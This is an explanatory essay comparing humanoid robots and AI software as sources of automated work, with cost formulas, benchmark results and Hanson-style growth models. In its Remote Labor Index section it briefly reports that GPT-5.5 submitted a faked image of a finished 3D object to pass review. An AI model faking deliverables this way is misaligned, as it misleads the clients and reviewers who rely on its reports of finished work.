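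Emulations would fall between androids and disembodied software. Those doing research, law or administration might live entirely in virtual environments. Others would need bodies, but not necessarily human-sized ones. Hanson roughly estimated that these bodies could be a few millimetres tall, with minds sped up to match their faster movements. Many billions could live in the space of one skyscraper, and their pay would cover little more than rent for a tiny body and a few cubic centimetres of space, plus electricity and a network connection.

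Emulations would matter economically because they could be copied. Hanson guessed that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy only millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. An employer could train a few emulations intensively and then copy the best.

He pictured the economy's tasks as a landscape, with the tasks people do best on high ground and those machines do best under the sea. As machines improve, the water rises. It usually covers a little land at a time, and people doing the remaining tasks often gain, because their work complements the machines'. But an emulation would be about as good as a person at most things, so a large part of the landscape would lie at nearly the same height, and a small rise in the water could cover many jobs at once.

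Hanson expected growth to accelerate sharply after that, because factories can make machine workers faster than families can raise human ones, computing gets cheaper faster than the economy grows, and a larger computer industry would improve its products faster still. He also pointed to earlier jumps in growth. By his estimates, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering and every 900 years under farming, while the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. Three eras are a small sample for predicting a fourth. Hanson also said on his blog that the printed opening was "a bit too boldly" worded. His draft had said that such a change "may" come, but the magazine's version said he expected it.

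In the essay, Hanson claimed that machines able to do most important *mental* tasks would be enough for very rapid growth. This matters a great deal for the choice between androids and software. His formal growth model dates from 1998, ten years before the essay.

### How language models arrived

Software could do a great deal of mental work before androids could, though it took a form that none of these writers had described. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. To train such a model, engineers have it predict each next fragment of an enormous amount of text and adjust its internal numbers to make the right fragment more likely. OpenAI trained its GPT models this way, on text taken largely from the web, and released ChatGPT in November 2022.

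Google invented the transformer, but its other founder, Sergey Brin, said in *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025) that the company did not take it seriously enough, spent too little on computing power for it, and was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". OpenAI, which had hired some of Google's researchers, "ran with it" and made the transformer famous. Brin thought Google could still compete because of its long history of neural-network research, its data centres, and the AI chips it had been designing for about twelve years.

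Tyler was right that a company would lead, and half right about which kind. Money mattered, as he had said it would. According to Fortune, Google's annual revenue from search advertising grew from $80 million in 2000 to just under $200 billion in 2024, which paid for a lot of research. But Google, which had the most to spend, was not the first to bet on the idea. One plausible reason is that a wrong answer from Google could damage a very profitable product, while OpenAI had no such product to protect.

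Search companies also had a smaller advantage in training data than it seemed, because others could copy the web too. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, gives away copies of billions of web pages, and OpenAI used them to train GPT-3 in 2020. Stock traders were a reasonable second guess, since the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer set up the AI laboratory DeepSeek in 2023.

Tyler's point about short cycles of building and testing has held up best. A model learning to predict text doesn't have to wait for anything to happen in the physical world, because the right answer is already on the page. But he was wrong about Go. A program from Google's DeepMind beat one of the world's best players in 2016, but it could only play Go. Text was much more useful to learn from because people write about almost everything they do.

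He also expected that work on programming would be hard to sell. *The Awakening Marketplace* considers a "super-programmer" as a fourth possible origin, but suggests that programming may be just an implementation detail, since programs still have to do something. But AI companies found that customers would pay well for programming. Brin told the Stanford audience that coding has "a lot of market value" and that better coding makes for better AI. Tyler had worried that earning money would conflict with building machines that build machines, but that conflict has largely disappeared.

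Hanson was right that human-level thinking might arrive as software that anyone with enough computers could copy, but wrong about how it would be developed. He thought Cyc, a project whose staff had spent 23 years entering common-sense facts by hand, might eventually contain enough facts to start reading on its own. Language models learned from text from the start, without hand-entered facts.

This error affects Hanson's economics as well as his dates. He assumed that machines would be copies of people, with human strengths and weaknesses, and so expected them to become able to do most jobs at about the same time. An emulated brain would already know how to use hands and would lack only the hands themselves. Language models have much more uneven abilities. They can be far better than most people at mathematics with no knowledge of how a match feels between the fingertips. Because they can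 do some tasks that people find hard but not some that people find easy, his argument for a sudden takeover of jobs is weaker for the machines that actually arrived.

Nobody quoted here predicted that training a program to guess the next word would enable it to write code and prove theorems. Dyson's host at Google probably came closest, with the remark about books for an AI to read. Etzioni and his colleagues had at least identified the ability to read as the missing part. Once programs could read, they could use the manual, and companies could build something very like the softbot, a program that takes a request in plain English and carries it out by issuing commands to a computer.

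### Software in December 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares models by the length of the tasks they can finish. It gives them a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long it takes a person. A model's score has usually been the task length at which it succeeds about half the time, so a model with a "one-day" score still fails many one-day tasks. By November 2026 the best models were well past a day. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe these abilities in their title as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure".

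The most famous result was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it by working with Claude, the company's AI, and announced it on 20 November 2026. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

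Michael Rubinstein (2026), a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran separate checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that a second, independently written checker found no errors in the nearly 1.5 million statements on which the results depend. Rubinstein ran these checks using Claude Code, Anthropic's program for carrying out work on a computer, so a descendant of the softbot also helped verify the proof. Explaining the proof to people is taking longer than checking it, and Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and was still unfinished.

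In 1948, Turing listed mathematics as a suitable field for a brain without a body, and this proof is strong evidence that he was right. A mathematician guided the search, however, and the proof does not show that Claude is human-level in every kind of mental work.

Software has also begun to speed up AI development, as Tyler expected. In a small trial, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Some used Anthropic's Fable 5 and others its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times. The trial covered only one task, and people still did part of the work. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer Anthropic model, METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

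The models do worse when nobody can quickly check the answer. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a test in which METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI. Its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also judged philosophical arguments less well than people did. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

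All of this is desk work, so the models did not fail because they lacked a body. Slow feedback, which Tyler gave as the reason for avoiding robots, is a likelier explanation. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics by rewarding correct answers, which a computer can recognise at once. But it may take months to learn whether a research plan was any good. Feedback is also slow in physical work, because a robot has to wait for the cup to fall before it can learn that its grip was too loose.

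## What an hour of work costs from an android and from a program

If the first human-level machine had been an android, it might have made little difference to the economy at first. It would probably have been expensive, slow and unreliable, and it would have replaced a few workers at most. A second one would have cost nearly as much to build. Several people have stated parts of this argument, but nobody seems to have made all of it in one place.

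The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall made the point about economic value in *AI*, a Foresight Institute blog post from around 2010. He wrote that researchers already had the techniques to build a machine equivalent to "a dull but functional human". He thought nobody would pay for it yet, because an enormous project would yield only "the economic value of one more dull human". Hall had in mind a program running on a rack of servers, but his reasoning works better for androids because programs are so easy to copy.

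Moravec complained in the 1990s that the best robots cost as much as houses, and some still do. Edwards (2026), in *Humanoids won't scale on factory floors until costs drop*, reports that one leading developer puts the cost of a humanoid at several hundred thousand dollars. He argues that a factory would have to run such a machine around the clock to recover its cost, and that a factory that busy could buy specialised equipment instead. The best humanoids pick about 1,000 parcels an hour in demonstrations, while specialised sorting robots pick between 1,300 and nearly 3,000. Edwards co-founded a company that automates parcel handling, so he has an interest in the comparison, but a machine designed for one job usually beats a general one at it.

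Androids would also be hard to produce in large numbers. According to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026), a modern humanoid contains 20 to 40 precision gearboxes called harmonic reducers, and the parts that move its joints make up 40 to 60 percent of its materials cost. The maker has to buy a new set of these parts for every robot. In July 2026 Elon Musk told analysts that Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, would be the company's hardest product ever to manufacture at scale, partly because "there is no existing supply chain" for it.

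### The hourly cost of an android

Whether an android is worth buying depends on what it costs to get as much correct work from it as a person does in an hour:

Cost per hour = (yearly cost of the purchase price + maintenance + energy and computing + human supervision) ÷ (hours worked per year × speed relative to a person × share of work done correctly)

The yearly cost of the purchase price is the yearly payment on a loan for that amount, repaid in equal instalments over the robot's working life. For a price P, an interest rate r and a life of n years, the payment is P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n). The table gives two invented cases, an early android and a mature one, both at 10 percent interest.

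| | Early android | Mature android |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase price | $150,000 | $20,000 |
| Working life | 3 years | 5 years |
| Yearly cost of the price | $60,317 | $5,276 |
| Other yearly costs | $35,000 | $4,000 |
| Hours worked per year | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Speed relative to a person | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Share of work done correctly | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Hours of human work replaced per year | 960 | 4,560 |
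| **Cost per hour of human work** | **about $99** | **about $2** |

The early android runs for twice as many hours as a full-time worker but does only about half as much work. If that worker costs an employer $30 an hour (another invented figure), nobody would buy the android to save money. The mature android replaces more than two workers for less than a tenth of their pay.

The early android's hourly cost depends more on its performance than on its purchase price. If the maker gave the android away, the owner would still spend $35,000 a year on upkeep and supervision for only 960 hours of work. That is about $36 an hour, too much for the android to be worth having. If the price stayed at $150,000 but the android worked as long, as fast and as accurately as the mature one, an hour would cost about $21, and the android would be worth buying.

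Supervision can also cost far more than everything else. Edwards distinguishes teleoperation, in which a person steers one robot and can do little else, from a system in which one supervisor looks after 50 or more robots and steps in when something unusual happens. A $30-an-hour operator for each early android would add $125 to every hour of work replaced, while a supervisor shared among 50 would add $2.50. Even in the mature case, sharing one supervisor among 50 robots for 6,000 hours would cost $3,600 per robot, leaving $400 a year for repairs, electricity and computing.

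The formula understates the cost of a robot's work because it counts the time lost to a failure but not the damage. If a robot drops one plate in five, its owner also has to pay for the broken plates.

### Speed, reliability and new tasks

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), Epoch AI's review of what autonomous robots could do in early 2026, found that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people. The review counted any robot that did a task well, whatever its shape. The early android, at 0.3 times human speed, is therefore near the fast end of that range. At a tenth of human speed, its work would cost nearly $300 an hour.

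They do not think speed is the main obstacle, since a robot can work 20 hours a day. At a third of human speed, it would do nearly seven hours of a person's work in that time, or most of a shift. At a tenth of human speed, it would do two hours' work. Slowness matters least at home, where a robot that takes half an hour to fold the laundry still saves its owner from doing it.

The next table applies the formula to some of the results that Rivière and Denain collected, as if every robot had the early android's costs and working hours. That is certainly wrong for some of them, so the last column shows only how much the task matters.

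| Task | Robot from | Work done correctly | Speed relative to a person | Cost per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plugging connectors into battery packs | CATL | 99% | About 1 | $24 |
| Folding napkins | DYNA Robotics | 99.4% | 0.6 | $40 |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Figure | 95% | 0.25 | $100 |
| Lacing shoes | ByteDance | 83% | 0.2 | $144 |
| Folding jeans | Physical Intelligence | 75% | 0.1 or less | $318 or more |

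The numbers for connectors are the manufacturer's own. If they are right, even a $150,000 humanoid would be worth buying for that one job. Figure's package sorter, which worked for an hour in an uncut video, gives almost the same result as the early case.

A robot that can only plug in connectors has limited use, though. Rivière and Denain consider the main bottleneck to be transfer, a robot's ability to handle objects, places and tasks it did not practise on. Physical Intelligence showed a robot unlocking a door with a key, but did not show it unlocking a different door with a different key. A Google DeepMind robot succeeded at lacing a shoe 70 percent of the time after 2,000 demonstrations of an easy version of the task, and 40 percent of the time after 3,000 demonstrations of a messier version. Nobody had shown a robot assembling a piece of flat-pack furniture. In the closest attempt,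 a robot held planks in position while a person drove all the screws.

The formula omits the cost of teaching the android, which some employers can ignore. For a laundry that folds 200,000 identical towels, the teaching cost per towel is negligible. But a plumber works in a different kitchen every day, and an android that needed hundreds of demonstrations for each kitchen would never earn back the cost of teaching it. It would have to transfer what it learned in one kitchen to the next. That ability also separates an android from very adaptable factory equipment.

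Edwards disagrees about where the problem lies. He thinks the core technology is mostly ready and that price is holding manufacturers back. The two views are compatible because Edwards is writing about factories, where engineers can arrange the surroundings to suit the robot. In homes, the robots' limited abilities are clearly the larger problem. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) takes the figure in its title from Stanford's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field. An early android that failed 88 percent of the time would cost about $660 for each hour of housework, not counting the cost of anything it broke.

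There is some evidence that the remaining problems will be solved quickly. A roboticist set a series of hard tasks for humanoids, including turning a key and spreading peanut butter, and Physical Intelligence's robots did them within months. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he said he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected the tasks to require a sense of force, but more video demonstrations were enough. This only partly counts against Brooks's view that dexterity has to wait for better touch sensing. Rivière and Denain put the robots' average success on these tasks at about 52 percent, so they may still need better touch sensing to become reliable.

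### What humanoids cost and where they work

Some humanoids already cost less than the mature android. Rivière and Denain give prices of $130,000 for Figure's robot, $20,000 for 1X's Neo and $13,500 for the Chinese company Unitree's G1. The average price of Unitree's humanoids was 167,600 yuan, or roughly $24,000, in the first three quarters of 2025, according to the company's filing for its stock market listing, as reported in CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026).

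These robots are priced like the mature android but lack its abilities. In one demonstration, a G1 watering house plants poured the water more or less at random, sometimes onto the leaves and sometimes onto the floor. Neo has also watered plants, but apparently with a person controlling it. American buyers may also lose access to the cheapest models. Edwards reports that the US communications regulator has moved to ban imports of Chinese humanoids on security grounds.

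Chinese companies make nearly all of the humanoids that exist. More than 13,000 shipped worldwide in 2025, according to Omdia figures in Fortune (2026). AgiBot and Unitree each shipped over 5,000, while Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred at most. For the first half of 2026, TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* gives an estimate of 19,100, Counterpoint Research (2026) estimates just over 22,000, and Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) cites an IDC estimate of nearly 25,000. The estimates differ by about a quarter, but all three show shipments growing roughly fourfold or more in a year.

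Few of these robots do the work an android would do. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60 percent of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research or collecting training data. About 19 percent went into service work such as guiding visitors, 13 percent into manufacturing and 5 percent into warehouses. According to Interesting Engineering, Unitree's own filing shows that only about 9 percent of the humanoids it sold in 2025, or roughly 500 robots, went into real industrial use. IDC (2026) put over 85 percent of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

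Factories and warehouses received about 4,000 humanoids in those six months, based on Counterpoint's shares. If each matched the early android's performance and its 4,000 working hours a year, together they would do the work of about 1,900 full-time people.

Even that probably assumes too many hours of work. Interesting Engineering describes the use of a Figure humanoid at a BMW factory in South Carolina as one of the best-documented deployments. Over eleven months, the robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours. That is a useful rate of 72 parts an hour, but 1,250 hours is less than a third of a 4,000-hour year. If the early android worked that few hours and its other inputs stayed the same, it would cost about $290 an hour. Agility Robotics has logged 65,000 hours with its humanoid, Digit, across nine customer sites. Interesting Engineering's best estimate is that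 about 75 Digits are in service, so each has averaged fewer than 900 hours in total.

These are pilots, and owners may use later robots much more intensively. But the pilots are better evidence than market forecasts, which vary widely. Interesting Engineering cites eight forecasts for the humanoid robot market in 2035 that range from about $9 billion to $251 billion.

### The hourly cost of a program

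The cost of a program's work includes training the program, running it and checking its results. Failures raise that cost, as they do for a robot. If a program succeeds at one job in six, the customer pays for six attempts, on average, to get one usable piece of work.

The Remote Labor Index, created by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, is the best test of what this means in practice. It consists of 240 real projects from the freelancing site Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The projects were worth just over $144,000 in total, or about $600 each. Professionals took a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9 hours per project. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

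In October 2025 the best AI system produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of the projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent, according to a Chinese article, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). US export controls interrupted the test after 218 projects, but Fable 5 would have scored 14.6 percent even if it had failed every remaining project.

The testers also limited the cost of each model's work on a project. Dividing this limit by the share of projects the model completed acceptably gives the most that an acceptable project could have cost, on average, a customer who tried the model on every project.

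| Model | Acceptable work | Spending limit per project | Highest cost per acceptable project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | $150 | $932 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $602 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $794 |

A customer who sent every project to Fable 5 could therefore have paid more than the $600 value of a freelancer's work. The true figures could be lower, because spending may not have reached the limit. But a customer who knew in advance which projects Fable 5 would do well would have paid at most $150 for each. That is about $5 per hour of human work, based on the average project length of 28.9 hours, compared with up to $32 for the customer who tried everything and $21 for the freelancer. The conversion assumes that the successful projects were of average length. This is at least plausible, because longer tasks, which are usually harder for AI, were not harder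 here.

Checking adds to these costs. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing human reviewers with AI reviewers, which overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked image of the finished object, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape. If a $30-an-hour employee needed an hour to check each attempt, checking would add $186 to the cost of every acceptable project from Fable 5. Programs therefore also need supervision, which is a large part of their cost while success rates are this low.

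Newer models do better on some kinds of office work. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) graded models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. That is partial credit, so an employee still has to supply the missing third, which can mean redoing much of the work. In an earlier attempt, in February, AI failed every task that one of Epoch's researchers gave it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that software agents fail about one attempt in three. It also finds that robots fail 88 percent of household tasks, though the tests were different.

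Speed is also improving. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeds 72.6 percent of the time at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Allowing for failures, the average time per success fell from about 114 minutes to 55. Halving task time from one model to the next without changing any motors would be valuable to a robot maker.

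Prices can fall even faster than that. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, beats Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 5 percent of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI chose the tests behind that claim, and they are not the Upwork projects. But if some model matched Fable 5 on those projects at a twentieth of the cost, even the customer who tried everything would pay at most $47 for each acceptable project, plus the cost of checking, which would then make up most of the total.

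### How far copies can spread

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, from September, reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Counterpoint Research counted just over 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of the year, according to *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. That is more than 30,000 weekly users for each humanoid shipped.

The comparison shows how easily a program spreads, since most ChatGPT users already owned a phone or a computer and nobody had to ship them anything. It does not measure how much labour each technology replaces, because asking ChatGPT for a soup recipe, for example, does not replace a hired worker. If all the new humanoids performed as well as the mature android, they would do the work of about 87,000 full-time people, fewer than many single companies employ.

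Having so many users also makes training cheap per hour of work. If a model cost $1 billion to train and each of the 1.2 billion users got one hour of work from it a week, training would come to less than two cents an hour over a year. An android's maker can likewise spread the cost of designing the robot over many units, but it has to pay for gearboxes in every robot it builds.

But chips are scarce in 2026, which limits the number of copies. In a shortage, the price of an hour on a chip rises above the cost of electricity and a share of the chip's purchase price, to whatever the highest bidder will pay. If a trading firm would pay $20 for an hour that costs $2 to provide, a translator who wants the same hour has to match the $20 or wait.

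As a result, software spreads first to the work that pays best. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks are already not worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2, and they chose domains such as chip design, finance and quantitative trading for their benchmark. A capable program can therefore exist for some time before it does much routine office work, even though copying it is free.

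The shortage narrows the gap between software and androids but doesn't close it. Chips have to be manufactured, just as androids do, but androids need chips too. And a chip in a data centre can serve a lawyer in London in the morning and an engineer in Seattle in the afternoon, which an android can't do.

### Whether robots will become cheap too

One objection to the whole argument is that androids will get cheaper. The usual way to estimate the fall is Wright's law, under which the cost of making each unit drops by a fixed percentage every time the total number ever made doubles. If the percentage is 20, the second unit costs 80 percent as much as the first, and the fourth costs 64 percent. After ten doublings, the maker has built about a thousand units and the cost has fallen to 11 percent of the first unit's. Reducing it to about 1 percent takes another ten doublings, which means building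 about a million units.

Unitree's sales give a rough idea of the percentage for humanoids. The company sold five in 2023, at nearly 600,000 yuan each, and 410 in 2024, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*. In 2025 it shipped more than 5,500. Its total output therefore doubled about ten times while the average price fell by 72 percent, or about 12 percent per doubling.

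That estimate is probably too favorable to the robots. The five from 2023 were full-size H1s and most of the later ones were smaller, which explains part of the fall in price. Unitree doesn't appear to be selling at a loss to win customers, which would also make its prices misleading. eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public* reports an adjusted profit of 600 million yuan in 2025 on revenue of 1.71 billion, though these figures include its four-legged robots.

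Going from the early android's cost of $150,000 to the mature one's $20,000 would take about nine doublings of cumulative production if each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, or nearly sixteen if each cuts it by 12 percent. Figure had built at least 350 of its latest model by April 2026. From there, it would have to build about 180,000 robots at the faster rate, which a car company could do in a year, or about 20 million at the slower rate, which would take the whole car industry months.

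In the Foresight Institute's *Early Retirement*, Hall suggested, based on the falling price of computing, that a human-level AI costing a million dollars in 2020 would cost a thousand in 2030 and one dollar in 2040. If the cost of an android's body fell 20 percent each time the total number of robots built doubled, a thousandfold fall would require 31 doublings, or about two billion times as many robots.

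Wright's law also doesn't directly lower the cost of maintenance and supervision, which would come to $36 an hour even if the android were free. To lower that cost, robots have to become more capable, and androids share software's advantage that skills can be copied. In the Foresight Institute's *Early retirement — how soon?*, Hall pointed out that for machine maids and chauffeurs, "once learned, copying is cheap". A company that taught one android to wire a socket could send the skill to all its others overnight. Edwards adds that each time a supervisor helps a robot out of difficulty, the episode becomes training data for the rest.

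The argument that androids would matter little to the economy therefore holds for the first few thousand, but it weakens with every improvement in their software. The second android costs nearly as much to build as the first, but almost nothing to teach. If makers did get the cost down to $2 an hour, employers would want far more androids than the factories could supply, and for a while employers would pay much closer to $30 an hour.

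## How much the economy can grow when thinking is automated and manual work is not

Programs are already cheap to copy, but androids that could rewire a house do not exist. To see how much the lack of such androids might hold back the economy, it helps to start with a model in which machines can do every job. Hanson worked out such a model in 1998 in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. His machine workers could be emulated brains or any other programs good enough to replace a person. He covered manual work in one sentence, remarking that an emulation with "a well-engineered android body" could do all of it.

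### Hanson's model of full replacement

Hanson's production equation is:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour and M is ordinary computers. K is all other capital, including factories, roads and education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If α is 0.25, for example, 1 percent more labour raises output by about 0.25 percent. Labour is the sum of human and machine workers, L = H + U, so a machine worker can replace a person completely.

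In a competitive market, employers pay a worker what one more worker would add to output, which in this equation is αY/L. While machine workers are too expensive to buy, L consists only of people, so cheaper computers raise both output per person and wages. Once machine workers are worth buying, investors keep adding them until another one earns no more than an ordinary computer. From then on, wages fall with the price of computers, which Hanson assumed would halve every two years. Wages could eventually fall below what a person needs to live on, although people who owned a share of the machines could still get richer.

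The same change speeds up growth. Hanson's steady growth rate is:

Growth of Y = (growth of A + α × growth of H + γ × rate of fall in computer prices) ÷ (1 − β − γ)

He set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, with technology improving by 1 percent a year and the population growing by 1.5 percent. The price of computers halves every two years, which is a continuous fall of about 35 percent a year. This gives growth of 4.3 percent a year, so output doubles every 16 years. When machines can replace workers, labour's 0.25 moves from α to γ, and growth depends mostly on the falling price of computers rather than on slow population growth. Growth rises to 45 percent a year, and output doubles every 18 months.

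Hanson considered these assumptions conservative. In one variation he let technology improve with production experience, and the results became extremely sensitive. Cutting the human share from 0.25 to 0.241 shortened the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. He also cited his own projection from past growth, in which the world economy would start to double every year or two around 2025, but this has not happened.

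Hanson thought some jobs might stay human because people might value the status of having a real person serve them. If such jobs kept a share of 0.05, output would double every 27 months instead of every 18. He was not writing about manual work, but his equation doesn't depend on why machines can't do a job, so the same share could represent work that no robot can do. For manual work, the share would have to be much larger than 0.05. If two thirds of labour's 0.25 share stayed human, the equation would give growth of about 12 percent a year, doubling output in just under six years.

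Hanson also assumed that machine workers would get cheaper as fast as computers, which is reasonable for programs but not for androids. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, cite figures that put the average price of an industrial robot, adjusted for inflation, at more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025. The source dates from 2021, so the last few years are a forecast. At that rate, the price halves about every 13 years. If machine workers got cheaper that slowly, Hanson's equation would give growth of about 13 percent a year instead of 45. His model also assumes that new machines appear instantly and never wear out, which is less accurate for androids than for programs.

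### What happens when only thinking is plentiful

Hanson's equation multiplies the inputs together, so a scarce input can slow growth but never stop it. With enough computers, output could rise without limit even if the number of plumbers stayed the same. A more general equation lets the scarce input become a true bottleneck. It divides work into cognitive work, C, and physical work, P:

Y = [aC^ρ + (1 − a)P^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

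Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. The weight a is cognitive work's share of income at the start, when C and P are both 1 and output is therefore also 1.

If C grows without limit while P stays at 1, output approaches a ceiling of (1 − a)^(1/ρ) times its starting level for any σ below 1. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, so C^ρ is 1/C. With a at 0.35, ten times as much thinking shrinks the first term from 0.35 to 0.035, and the term approaches zero as thinking keeps growing. Only the 0.65 for physical work is left, so output approaches 1 ÷ 0.65, or 1.54 times its starting level.

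| σ | Output with 10 times as much thinking | Output with 1,000 times as much | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.46 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 0.8 | 1.94 | 3.89 | 5.60 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 11.2 | None |
| 2 | 3.09 | 137 | None |

When σ is low, the first tenfold increase in thinking produces nearly all the gain, so further progress in AI adds little. At 0.8 the economy still has a ceiling, but approaches it so slowly that people might not notice it for decades. At 1 the ceiling disappears, and the equation works like Hanson's.

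These figures are levels of output, not growth rates. If the economy took twenty years to reach a ceiling of 1.54, automating thinking would add about 2.2 percentage points a year to growth during those years and nothing afterwards. With a ceiling of 1.11, it would add about half a percentage point a year over the same period.

History has examples of σ both below and above 1, and Epoch AI's *Consequences of Automating Remote Work* gives one of each. Machines made food far easier to produce, but people can only eat so much, and agriculture is now just 1 to 2 percent of American output. Powered looms and spinning machines also made cloth far easier to produce, but textiles grew into a key part of Britain's economy. If σ is below 1, cognitive work will be like farming, and its share of income will shrink as machines take it over.

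### How much work needs no hands

The best-known estimate of how much work people can do from home comes from the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman, who studied in 2020 how much work could continue during the pandemic. According to Epoch AI, they went through nearly 1,000 occupations in O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor, and used survey answers to rule out those that people have to do in person, such as occupations whose workers hardly ever used email or mostly worked outdoors every day. They concluded that people could do 37 percent of American jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs paid 46 percent of all wages.

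Epoch AI looked at tasks instead of whole jobs. It had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, read every task description in the same database and decide whether a person could do the task remotely. GPT-4o judged that 34 percent of tasks could be done remotely, and a manual check of a small random sample found no obvious errors. That is close to Dingel and Neiman's 37 percent, but their figure counts occupations, and only 13 percent of occupations had all five of their most important tasks rated as remote. Epoch AI suggests that the figures differ because people lowered their standards for remote work during the pandemic. For example, a doctor can see a patient by video if necessary, but the job still includes pressing on the patient's stomach.

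Kording and Marinescu cite a much higher figure, 60 percent, for the share of workers who could telework at the height of the pandemic. But they count some highly skilled work as physical, such as surgery, classroom teaching and arguing a case in court, because somebody has to be there. So dividing work into C and P does not separate educated workers from uneducated ones.

The equation uses a share of income, not a share of tasks. If σ is 0.5, a cognitive share of 34 percent gives a ceiling of 1.52, while 46 percent gives 1.85 and 60 percent gives 2.5. But the 46 percent is a share of wages, which are only about two thirds of national income. If the owners of buildings and machines keep the rest, jobs that people can do from home account for about 31 percent of all income. The 0.35 in the table is therefore reasonable, but nobody has measured it exactly. It is also the share of work that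 a program could do without hands, and today's programs still do much of that work badly.

### How easily thinking can replace manual work

The value of σ matters more than the value of a, and people who disagree about AI and growth often disagree about σ without naming it. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the divide largely to economists' belief in production bottlenecks. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, similarly found that expert forecasters disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how quickly AI would improve.

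Epoch AI uses the pandemic to argue that σ is high. About a third of American workers suddenly switched to working from home in 2020, yet output fell by only about 9 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Much of that fall may have come from the millions of people who stopped working altogether. Fitting the equation to American data since 2008 gave a σ of 12.9, which Epoch AI says readers should take with "a huge grain of salt".

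The pandemic is poor evidence on this point. The tasks that moved online were the easiest to move, and the same people went on doing them. That is evidence about a, because it shows that a lot of office work never needed an office. It does not show that more office work could have replaced the nurses, farm workers and delivery drivers who kept going to work. Epoch AI considers this alternative reading and replies that a larger remote share would also make automation more valuable. That is true, but with σ below 1, output would still have a ceiling.

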